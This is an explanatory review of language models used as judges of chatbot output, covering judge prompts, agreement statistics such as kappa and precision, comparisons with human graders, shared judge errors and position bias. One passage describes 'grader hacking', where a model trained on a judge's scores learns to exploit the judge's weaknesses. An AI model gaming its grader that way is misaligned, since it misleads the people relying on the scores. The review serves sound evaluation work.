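# Language models as judges of AI output in production: what they measure well and where they mislead

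## What a judge model does and how its verdicts are checked

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. It reads one or more chatbot replies along with instructions on what counts as a good reply, then returns a verdict such as "yes", "7 out of 10" or "the second answer is better". Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. A company whose assistant answers customers all day cannot pay people to read every conversation, but a judge can grade them all overnight by the same written criteria.

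A support team might ask a judge model whether a reply made sense and whether the customer was upset. Neither question requires unusual reading skill. But the judge has only the written record, and the team mostly cares about outcomes the record may not contain, such as whether the refund arrived, so a verdict that is correct about the text can still be wrong about the outcome.

### Where the technique came from

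For most of the two decades before 2023, automatic grading of text meant counting words. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a system's output shares with a human-written reference text. ROUGE, which was designed for summaries, works on a similar principle. Both rely on good answers resembling each other, which they often don't in conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who proposes going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and suggests something active. A model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing, which is a sensible response but gets a BLEU score of 0.

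The same paper compared such scores with human ratings of individual replies. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap measure reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings. On technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the paper found no correlation distinguishable from zero. The ratings from two randomly chosen halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95, so people did agree on what a good reply was. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.88 between human evaluation and BLEU-4, the version of BLEU that counts matching runs of up to four words, so a team choosing a chatbot by that score would have tended to choose one that people rated poorly.

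OpenAI released a testing framework called Evals alongside its GPT-4 model in March 2023, with a template for "model-graded evals". The announcement, *GPT-4*, described the model as "surprisingly capable of checking its own work". A later OpenAI guide gives an example in which a model writes a joke. A model is then asked in a new prompt whether the joke is funny, and the joke passes if the answer ends in "yes". The guide warns that model grading has an error rate and that teams should compare it with human evaluation before running it at scale.

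The first systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, followed in June 2023. The researchers wrote 80 two-turn questions, had six models answer them, and compared GPT-4's preferences with people's. Excluding ties, the two agreed more than 80% of the time. The researchers printed their judge prompts in full, and others copied them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, uses the pairwise prompt almost word for word.

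The 2023 designs are still in use, although some of the products are being retired. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted Evals dashboard and interface, and directs users to the testing tool Promptfoo. Promptfoo's yes/no check still uses OpenAI's public prompt, according to its *Model-graded Closed QA*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also offers "model-graded" scorers in its Inspect software. Testers can write a custom criterion into the template or have several models vote.

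### One verdict, step by step

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole operation as

$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the text to grade, *C* is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps earlier messages), the circled plus joins them into one input, and *E* is the evaluation that the model generates from it. Apart from what the model learned in training, only *x* and *C* can affect the verdict. For example, the judge cannot check a reply against the refund policy unless someone puts the policy into the context.

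The team first decides whether to show the judge a single reply, a reply with the question before it, a whole conversation, or the full trace, which is the stored record of a run, including the system's calls to outside tools. How the material is presented matters even when the words are the same. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn conversation across two prompts, GPT-4 sometimes lost track of which earlier answer a follow-up question referred to. Showing the complete conversation in one prompt greatly reduced the problem.

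The rubric is the written criteria the judge applies. In the standard 2023 prompt, it does little more than list six qualities: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge combines all six into one verdict, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed. Some more recent rubrics spell out decision rules. Schäfer (2026), in *The Rage Clicks of LLM apps*, a post for the monitoring vendor Langfuse, publishes a judge prompt for customer distress that states what counts and what doesn't, and works through five examples.

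The team also chooses the form of the verdict. Zheng and colleagues describe a choice between two answers, a score for a single answer, and grading against a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists these as the common formats, and a plain yes/no question is another. Ranking many systems by comparing answers in pairs takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores can miss small differences, and they may shift when the team changes the judge. The formats can also disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 but then fail to prefer the first in a direct comparison.

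In live support the choice is narrower, because the customer received only one reply and there is nothing to compare it with. Schäfer favors yes/no verdicts because they can be used directly as a filter or an alert. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for its grading tools, recommends a smooth score instead, but for training a model against the judge, where small improvements need to show up in the grade.

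A reference answer helps most when the judge would otherwise have to work out the correct answer itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten math questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt, 6 of 20 when told to solve the problem first, and 3 of 20 when given a solution it had produced separately, without seeing the answers. A current model would handle grade-school arithmetic without a reference, but it might still misjudge answers about one company's warranty terms, because it cannot deduce terms it has never seen.

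Here is a short judge prompt for the question whether a reply made sense:

> Read the conversation below and then the assistant's last reply. The reply makes sense if it responds to what the customer asked, fits what was said earlier, and does not contradict itself. Ignore its length and tone. You cannot see the customer's account or the company's policies, so do not judge whether the facts are right. Give your reason in one sentence. Then write YES if the reply makes sense or NO if it does not.
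>
> Conversation: {conversation}
>
> Last reply: {reply}

And one for the question whether the customer was upset:

> Read the customer's messages in the conversation below. Decide whether the customer was upset with the assistant or the company at any point. Count open anger, insults, and statements that the service is useless. Do not count a blunt question, mild annoyance, or a request to speak to a person. Quote the words you relied on, or write "none". Then write YES if the customer was upset or NO if not.
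>
> Conversation: {conversation}

A program fills the slots in curly braces, sends the text to the judge and extracts the verdict from the reply. The extraction can introduce errors. OpenAI's score grader turns any non-numeric output into 0, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a formatting error is recorded as the lowest possible grade.

Both prompts ask for the reason before the verdict, as do OpenAI's joke example and the prompts of Zheng and colleagues. A language model writes its answer in order, so the reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Schäfer's template puts the score before the comment. The order probably matters less with a model that reasons privately before answering. Stated reasons make verdicts easier to review, but they are weak evidence of what produced the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues print a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in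 Japan and preferred the first, praising it as more detailed. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 preferred the other answer and praised that one as more detailed.

### Four places to put a judge, and what a mistake costs in each

Many teams begin with tests before release. They run each new version of the assistant on a fixed set of questions and have the judge grade the answers. OpenAI's guide suggests building such tests into the automated checks that every software change has to pass. The team looks at totals, so one wrong verdict does little harm, but errors that consistently favor one version do far more. For example, if the new version writes smoother prose and the judge rewards smoothness, the team releases it for the wrong reason.

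Mistakes matter more when the judge is used as a gate, because it checks each reply before the customer sees it and blocks those that fail, so every mistake affects someone. Over-flagging, or calling good replies bad, replaces a correct answer with a canned apology. Under-flagging lets a bad reply through, and the team may relax its other checks because it believes the gate is catching the bad replies.

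In monitoring, the judge reads real users' conversations after they happen, and the team tracks how often it flags things such as an upset customer. A judge that consistently misses half of all upset customers will understate their number but still show whether it is rising or falling. If the judge's errors change, however, the team may mistake that for a change in the product. A new judge model is an obvious cause of such a change, and teams cannot always avoid switching models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both on its list of permitted grader models, on 14 January 2027.

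In routing, a conversation goes to a human agent when the judge flags it. If the judge flags too many conversations, it uses up staff time, and staff eventually stop taking the flags seriously. If it flags too few, some customers are left talking to a machine when they need a person. A judge that is good enough for a weekly chart may be unfit for routing, because errors that average out on the chart still affect individual customers.

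### The judged signal and the target

A judge model detects a signal in the text, such as an angry tone or a fluent answer. The team uses this judged signal as a proxy for the target, which is what they want to know, such as whether the company let the customer down or whether the answer solved the problem. How well the signal matches the target depends on the customers and products, so improving how accurately the judge reads the text cannot show how well the two match.

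Schäfer's distress prompt shows the gap. In one of its worked examples, a customer reports that the last suggestion still didn't work and asks to speak to someone. The correct score under the rubric is "false", although the accompanying comment describes the customer as frustrated. The score is right because the signal covers only profanity or intense frustration, but a team that wants to know whom the assistant has failed would miss this customer. Schäfer says that the signal has low recall because most frustrated users never curse, and recommends it as a way to find conversations worth reading. It seems well suited to that purpose, but it would badly underestimate how many customers are unhappy.

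The judge can also correctly flag a conversation in which the assistant answered well. Another example in the same prompt is a customer who swears about a feature that has been broken for weeks. The judge correctly flags this, but a team that reads the flags as a grade for the assistant could blame it for a fault in the product.

Training a model on a judge's scores can widen the gap between those scores and human ratings, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. OpenAI's documentation calls this "grader hacking." The model keeps getting high scores from the judge, but human experts rate the same answers poorly.

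Checking a judge means comparing its verdicts with someone else's, and the choice of whose affects which errors the check can find. Human labels come from people who read the same text as the judge but took no part in the conversation. Self-reports come from the customer, as a rating or a plain statement. Human labels can show that the judge misread the text, but they are much less able to show that the text itself is misleading, because the labelers also have only the text to go on. For example, if a customer signs off with a polite thank-you but never gets the refund, the judge and the labeler will probably both call the conversation a success, and only the customer or the payment record could show that they were wrong.

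Zheng and colleagues collected judgments from both recruited labelers and users. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions the researchers wrote, 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, compared models' answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and voted for the reply they preferred. Those votes come close to self-reports, though a visitor trying out a chatbot has less at stake than a customer with a missing parcel.

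Human labels also depend on how researchers collect and combine them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%. A report could give either figure alone as "agreement with experts". Labelers should not see the judge's verdict. When people in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning, and in 34% of cases the people were willing to change their choice. GPT-4 may often have been right, but labels gathered that way would still be a poor test of it.

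### Why 92% agreement can hide a weak judge

Suppose people read 200 replies and find that 20 of them do not make sense. The judge flags 12 of the same 200, including 8 of those 20.

| | People: bad | People: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Judge passes it | 12 | 176 | 188 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The judge and people agree on 8 + 176 = 184 of the 200 replies, or 92%. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because a judge that never flagged anything would agree on all 180 fine replies and score 90%. As *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) explains, when one class is much larger than the other, raters reach high agreement simply by agreeing on that class.

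Three other measures from the same table are more informative. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of bad replies that the judge flags (8 of 20, or 40%). Specificity is the share of fine replies that it leaves unflagged (176 of 180, or about 98%). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (8 of 12, or 67%). This judge flags far too few replies, so a dashboard built on it would show 6% bad replies where people find 10%.

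Cohen's kappa tries to put the correction for chance into a single figure. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

People call 10% of the replies bad and the judge flags 6%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on "bad" in 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006 of cases and on "fine" in 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846, so the agreement expected by chance, *p_e*, is 0.852. The observed agreement is 0.92, which makes kappa (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is the score of a judge that never flags anything.

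Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when samples are unbalanced. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, uses kappa because its classes are unbalanced. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for the same reason, since kappa can fall sharply on an unbalanced sample even when raw agreement is high. This happened in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026). When 5% or 99% of cases had the property being judged, kappa dropped sharply even though the three human experts agreed 97–99% of the time.

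The 200-reply judge behaves the same way. If the base rate, the share of replies that are truly bad, falls from 10% to 1% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it catches 8 of the 20 bad replies in a set of 2,000 and wrongly flags 44 good ones. Raw agreement rises to 97%, kappa falls to 0.21, and precision falls to 15%, even though the judge is just as able to tell bad replies from good ones as before.

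Researchers who distrust kappa use Gwet's AC1 or PABAK, a version of kappa that adjusts for prevalence and bias. Both work better on skewed samples, but they score judges too highly when the goal is to find rare bad replies. In the original table, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91, while a judge that never flags anything would get 0.80 and 0.89. Coefficients that barely separate a weak judge from one that flags nothing are of little use to a team that wants to catch bad replies. The safest course is to publish the table's four counts so that readers can compute whichever measures they need.

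*KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models handle newly coined Korean words, follows the convention of reporting raw agreement together with kappa, the sample behind each number and the direction of disagreement. It also reports agreement by type of answer. Using three grading levels, the judge agreed with the human expert on 81% of 150 judgments overall, with 91% agreement on answers a model gave from the word alone and 72% on definitions it gave when also shown the word's usage. A support team would want separate agreement figures for, say, replies about opening hours and replies about disputed charges.

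These measurements are reliable only if the sample contains enough bad cases. With 20 bad replies, a measured sensitivity of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 64%. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 200 would contain about two bad replies, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Teams can collect more bad cases by oversampling conversations that the judge flagged. This doesn't bias precision, which is calculated only from flagged cases. But unless the team weights the cases back to their true proportions, the sensitivity estimate will be too high, because the sample underrepresents bad replies that the judge missed, and specificity, raw agreement and kappa will also be distorted.

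## Studies that compare judges with human graders

Researchers most often test a judge model by having people grade a set of items, running the judge on the same items, and counting how often the verdicts match. An item may be one reply, a pair of replies or a whole conversation. Often several people grade each item, and the researchers combine their verdicts into one label by majority vote or averaging.

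Comparing a judge with human labelers shows whether it interprets text as people do. This matters because a judge that misses sarcasm or loses track of who said what will get most other things wrong too. The comparison cannot show whether the text reflects what happened, since the labelers and the judge both see only the transcript.

The result also depends on choices such as what instructions the human graders received and how the researchers handled items the graders could not decide. These choices rarely appear next to the headline number, but undecided items greatly affect the best-known figure in the field.

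### The 80% figure from MT-Bench

In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, excluding ties, which was about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Many teams still report this kind of raw agreement as evidence that a judge is reliable.

In the spring of 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). They tested 21 models from nine providers, from the small Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three sets of paired answers. They used 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences from MT-Bench; 350 items from JudgeBench, many of them in math and coding, labeled by which answer is correct; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. With repeat runs and both answer orders, the models made about 541,000 judgments.

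On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human preference in 79% to 85% of cases, consistent with the earlier figure. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, which was 33 to 41 points below each judge's raw agreement when both are put on a 100-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%.

The researchers put this gap down to agreement by chance, but that cannot be the whole explanation. MT-Bench has three possible labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), and they take chance agreement to be about one third. Raw agreement of 84.9% would then give

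$$\kappa = \frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.77$$

which is far above 0.51. The rest of the gap probably arises because the two figures cover different items. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Working backward, a kappa of 0.51 with chance at one third corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. RewardBench has no ties, and there the average gap is only about 10 points, close to what the correction for chance produces by itself.

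The paper also says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it. Two graders who spread their verdicts evenly over three labels agree by chance a third of the time, compared with 82% of the time if both call 90% of replies fine.

A support team can inflate its own agreement figure in the same way by dropping replies from the sample when the labelers cannot decide whether those replies made sense. The judge will still have to grade similar replies every day.

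The choice of benchmark also changes how judges rank. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). Some of the shift is noise, because neighbors in the MT-Bench ranking differ by only 0.006 in kappa on average and a tiny difference can move a judge several places.

But the benchmarks also measure different things. Kappa on JudgeBench was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench it was 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. The newer models were much better at identifying the correct answer but hardly any better at predicting which answer people had preferred. A team that upgrades its judge should therefore expect more improvement in checking calculations than in picking the nicer reply.

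Norman and colleagues used one English-language template throughout and turned off private reasoning in the seven models that have it, so teams that leave reasoning on may see different results. They found that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly while favoring whichever answer appears in a certain position, so repeatability alone is poor evidence of accuracy.

### Which kinds of grading match people best

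A support team's questions are quite different from asking which of two answers people prefer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested judges on one written criterion at a time. They drew 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion from seven public datasets with human labels. Three of the judges were cheaper, faster language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For comparison, the researchers also scored individual human raters against the rounded average of the other raters, where the data allowed it.

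| Material | Type of verdict | Language-model judges match the label | One human rater matches the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' chemistry answers | yes/no | 76–79% | – |
| Chatbot replies about health | yes/no | 70–80% | – |
| Single chatbot turns | levels | 58–61% | 64% |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | levels | 47–57% | 65% |
| Dialogue replies, Topical-Chat | levels | 59–66% | 62% |
| Dialogue replies, PersonaChat | levels | 58–61% | 73% |
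| Long answers to Reddit users' questions | levels | 65–72% | 55% |
| General assistant replies | levels | 39–55% | – |
| Essays by language learners | levels | 14–30% | 51% |

The yes/no rows look best partly because a grader with only two options is more often right by chance, so comparing figures within a row is safer. On single chatbot turns and Topical-Chat, where the task is fairly close to judging whether a reply made sense, the judges did about as well as one more human rater. They fell at least 12 points short of that on PersonaChat and far short on learners' essays.

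Here too, the raw match rate can make a judge look better than it is. For the general assistant replies, a program that always gave the same score would have matched 60% of the labels, and all three language models matched fewer.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) studied 242 conversations between voice agents and customers with retail or telecom problems. They work at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. Three trained human graders and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the conversations using the same definitions. The human graders compared each conversation with an ideal version and traced every speech-recognition error, which took 24 to 36 minutes per case.

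The researchers divided the average human score by the average judge score, so 1 means the averages match and below 1 means the judge's average was higher. The ranges below cover both judges and three agent setups, which differed in what the agent knew about the user.

| What the graders scored | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.83–0.97 | 0.76–0.90 |
| Confirmation recall (asking for confirmation when needed) | 1.00–1.13 | 0.73–0.96 |
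| User experience | 0.47–0.56 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Reaching the goal despite speech-recognition errors | 0.12–0.27 | 0.38–0.66 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 4.03–6.08 | 1.19–1.75 |
| Safety recall | 3.07–5.64 | 1.06–1.63 |

The human and model averages are closest for turn efficiency and confirmation recall. Both probably depend on things a reader can find in the transcript, such as how many turns the task took. The averages differ most for safety. In telecom conversations where the agent had no information about the user, the human average for the safety of irreversible actions was 0.978, and GPT-4.1's works out to about 0.18. Singh and colleagues describe the human graders as stricter about safety, but if a high score means a safe conversation, the judge was stricter. Either way, a team could not substitute that judge's safety score for a person's.

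The three annotators gave fairly similar safety scores in that same setup (0.978, 0.865 and 0.876), so one unusual grader does not explain the gap. On reaching the goal, the judges gave much higher scores than the annotators did, but the annotators also disagreed with one another more on this measure than on any other. A team that finds such a pattern should probably rewrite the criterion before concluding that the judge is at fault.

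On user experience, the measure closest to whether the customer was upset, the judges' average scores were about twice the human annotators'. The annotators' own averages were close, differing by at most 0.037 in telecom. A dashboard built on these judges would have shown noticeably happier customers than the annotators saw in the same conversations.

These are ratios of averages, which are weaker evidence than agreement on individual conversations. If people flag 10 conversations out of 100 and the judge flags 10 others, the ratio is still 1. A few of the human averages for the two recall measures also exceed 1, which is impossible for a share of cases, so those scores need some caution. The large gaps are still informative, because graders who agree case by case cannot produce averages that differ by a factor of four.

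### Judges that share their mistakes

As a cheaper check, a team without human labels might ask a second model to grade the same conversations. If the two judges agree, the verdicts look more trustworthy, but how much more depends on whether the judges make their mistakes independently.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with language models and two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run as the decision models. The researchers expected that judges built so differently might make different mistakes.

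On all seven datasets with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The measure was a version of kappa for ordered scores that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Among Jev and the three language models, average agreement on learners' essays was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. The corresponding averages were 0.66 and 0.31 on general assistant replies, and 0.65 and 0.53 on Topical-Chat, where the gap was smaller.

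Part of this has a fairly innocent explanation. The judges used rubrics that the researchers had written, while the human raters followed each dataset's original instructions. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than the people did. Human raters may have unwritten conventions, such as forgiving small slips in a learner's essay, that all the judges would miss. The essay labels are also slightly high, because 47% of them fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded those up.

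The errors on individual items are a more serious problem because they were often shared. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, and found that 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. If the mistakes were independent, about 50% would have matched. For the Decider's most confident errors, 87% matched, compared with an expected 48%. The pattern was the same with more reasoning effort and with the vendors' more expensive models.

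The Decider graded the essays about as well as people did. In one configuration it matched 51.0% of the essay labels, compared with 51.4% for a human rater. The essays therefore contained enough information to grade them as people had, and the other judges fell short because of how they read or scored them.

A second judge is useful for finding conversations to review, because when two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong. It is much less useful for confirming verdicts they agree on, and a vote among a panel of judges has the same weakness.

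In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge numerical answers about company finances, where equivalent forms such as 0.146 and 14.6% should both count as correct. Their main judge was DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 3,000 of the same responses without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts, and the two judges agreed on 91.6% of them. One of the researchers then labeled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and another 252 on which they agreed, also without seeing the verdicts.

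With the two groups weighted back to their true proportions, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts (kappa 0.83) and Claude on 90.0%. Where the judges disagreed, the human sided with DeepSeek about three times in five. These figures imply that the human rejected about 6% of the verdicts on which both judges agreed. Because the judges agreed so often, these cases make up more than half of DeepSeek's mismatches with the human, and a team that reviewed only the disagreements between the judges would have missed them.

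### When scores move but comparisons hold

The same financial study shows that a judge with a consistent bias can still be useful. Ye and colleagues were studying compression, which makes a language model cheaper to run but lowers its quality somewhat. Compression methods often use a small sample of text as a guide, and the researchers wanted to know whether financial text worked better than general text. They had DeepSeek grade every compressed model's answers and then had Claude grade them again.

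Accuracy scores rose by 4 to 15 points when Claude replaced DeepSeek as the judge. DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the human grader and Claude more lenient, which may explain the increase. Every significant difference between the text samples remained significant and kept its direction, so the researchers would have reached the same conclusions about which text to use with either judge.

A lenient judge can still measure the difference between two versions if it is equally lenient toward both. If it adds 10 points to version A and 10 points to version B, the difference between them stays the same. The shift in Ye and colleagues was not uniform, so a small difference might have disappeared when the judge changed. The argument fails altogether when the leniency depends on something that differs between the versions, such as smoother prose.

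For a support team, this makes "the new assistant's replies make sense more often than the old one's" a safer claim than "94% of our replies make sense", because the 94% depends on the judge as well as the assistant. If the team switches judges in June and the rate jumps by 10 points, it can regrade some of May's conversations with the new judge to see how much of the jump came from the switch.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's results on whole chatbot dialogues, the judges matched the exact label less often than a human rater did. But on the kappa for ordered scores, Jev and the language models agreed with the labels at 0.35, while individual raters agreed with the other raters at 0.29. A consistent bias in the scores may also explain this difference, since the judges may have put the dialogues in roughly the right order but scored them too low.

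### Where experts disagree with one another

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. This is much harder than most of the cases so far, where people could usually say what a good answer looked like. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the experts' preference was the only available standard.

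Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart and felt strongly confident about both.

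The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and Fable 5 may be little better than guessing.

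Baig and colleagues traced part of the failure to the models often focusing on how well a proposal answered its research question, even though the rubric they were given told graders not to. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based mainly on the question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 also improved with more computation. It scored 48% at low effort and 60% at the maximum.

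Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement across all the revised judgments was 49%. It was clearly above chance only for revised judgments held with strong confidence, where it reached 68%, and requiring a 2-point gap in scores raised it further. The 77% therefore describes pairs on which people had a clear opinion. On ordinary pairs, a model would have had almost no human consensus to match.

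Human graders seem to have trouble agreeing on research proposals in general. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 pairs of proposals, one written by a model and one derived from a published paper. All three gave the same verdict on 5% to 12% of pairs, depending on the question. Three graders who picked at random among win, tie and loss would all agree about 11% of the time.

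It is tempting to treat human agreement as a ceiling: if two experts agree 77% of the time, no judge can be expected to do better. This is a useful warning against demanding 95% from a judge when the labelers themselves only reach 80%, but it is not literally true. Suppose that two graders are each right 87% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

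$$0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$$

of cases. A judge that was always right would match either of them 87% of the time, well above the supposed ceiling. It would match the majority of several such graders more often still, because their individual mistakes would partly cancel out. Rao and Callison-Burch make a related point about their own human raters, whose agreement with one another "does not bound a judge".

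A judge can also agree with human labels more often than a human rater does because it shares the labelers' biases. This may have happened with the long answers to Reddit users' questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A program given only the source of each answer matched 68% of the human labels. The three language-model judges matched 65% to 72%, and a human rater matched the others 55% of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than the program. The labels may reflect a real difference in quality between the two sources or a preference for ChatGPT's style, and agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

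Whether disagreement among people limits a judge therefore depends on its cause. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and classified the reasons they disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know the relevant earlier work. A judge that reads carefully and knows the literature could do better than people in these cases. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. There may be no correct verdict when the weights differ until someone decides what the grading is for.

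Time pressure may also have played a part. The researchers had 90 minutes for five questions with three proposals each, or about six minutes per proposal. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Support teams often give their labelers even less time, so some judgments that look difficult may only have been rushed.

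The expectations about facts, at least, can be checked by running the experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does this for a related skill. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, another program runs them, and the score depends on the results. On eight such tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's result using less than half as much computing time for its experiments, though the margin of error was wide. A low score against expert opinion is therefore weak evidence of how a model would score against experimental results. This does not show that the models were right on TASTE and the researchers wrong, because designing experiments is a different task from choosing between proposals.

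## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the quality fixed

Researchers can catch some of a judge's errors without human labels. They change something that should not affect the grade, such as the blank lines between paragraphs, and run the judge on both versions. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. These tests take little human work because a program can make the changes and count the differences. Unlike an agreement figure, they also show what the judge reacts to.

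Passing a test that changes only the presentation proves little by itself, because a judge that returns YES for every input would also pass. Good test suites therefore include some changes that should alter the verdict. The researcher also has to be right that the other changes don't affect the correct verdict. Adding an earlier message to a conversation, for example, can affect it.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, listed 12 possible biases and measured each by using a program to modify the material. The advanced models of the time did well overall but showed significant biases on some tasks. Later experiments have concentrated on a few of these biases, and their results vary widely with how the researchers changed the material.

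### The order of two answers

In the best-known test, a judge compares two answers, then compares them again in reverse order. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which its choice changes. Norman and colleagues tested 17 judges and found average flip rates of 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, while earlier studies they cite found 25% to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% on both benchmarks, but the newer GPT-5.4 had a flip rate of about 11%.

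A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong because of the order in which it sees the replies. Suppose a team compares its old and new assistants on 100 questions, and people would prefer the new reply on 57 of them. On 70 questions the difference is clear, and the judge always picks the reply people prefer. On the other 30 the replies are close, people split 15 to 15, and the judge picks whichever reply comes first.

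| | New reply wins when the old one comes first | New reply wins when the new one comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 70 clear pairs | 42 | 42 |
| 30 close pairs | 0 | 30 |
| All 100 pairs | 42 | 72 |

If the team always shows the old reply first, the new assistant wins 42 of 100 comparisons and the team keeps the worse product. Ten more runs would each give 42 again. Swapping the order shows that order affects the result, and the average of the two orders, 57, is correct here because people split evenly on the close pairs.

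Norman and colleagues found this combination in two judges they class as widely deployed in production. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. They define position bias as how far the first answer's share of verdicts is from one half when every pair appears in both orders. In the example above, the first reply wins 130 of 200 verdicts, or 65%, so the bias is 0.15.

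The published bias figures are larger than this definition seems to allow. A flipped pair gives the first position at most one extra win in two verdicts, so without ties the bias cannot exceed half the flip rate. Qwen's flip rate on MT-Bench was 19%, which would cap its bias at about 0.095. The researchers may have counted ties or used a slightly different formula. The flip rates don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. Qwen almost never changed its verdict when it saw the same input again, but it changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench when the order of the answers was swapped.

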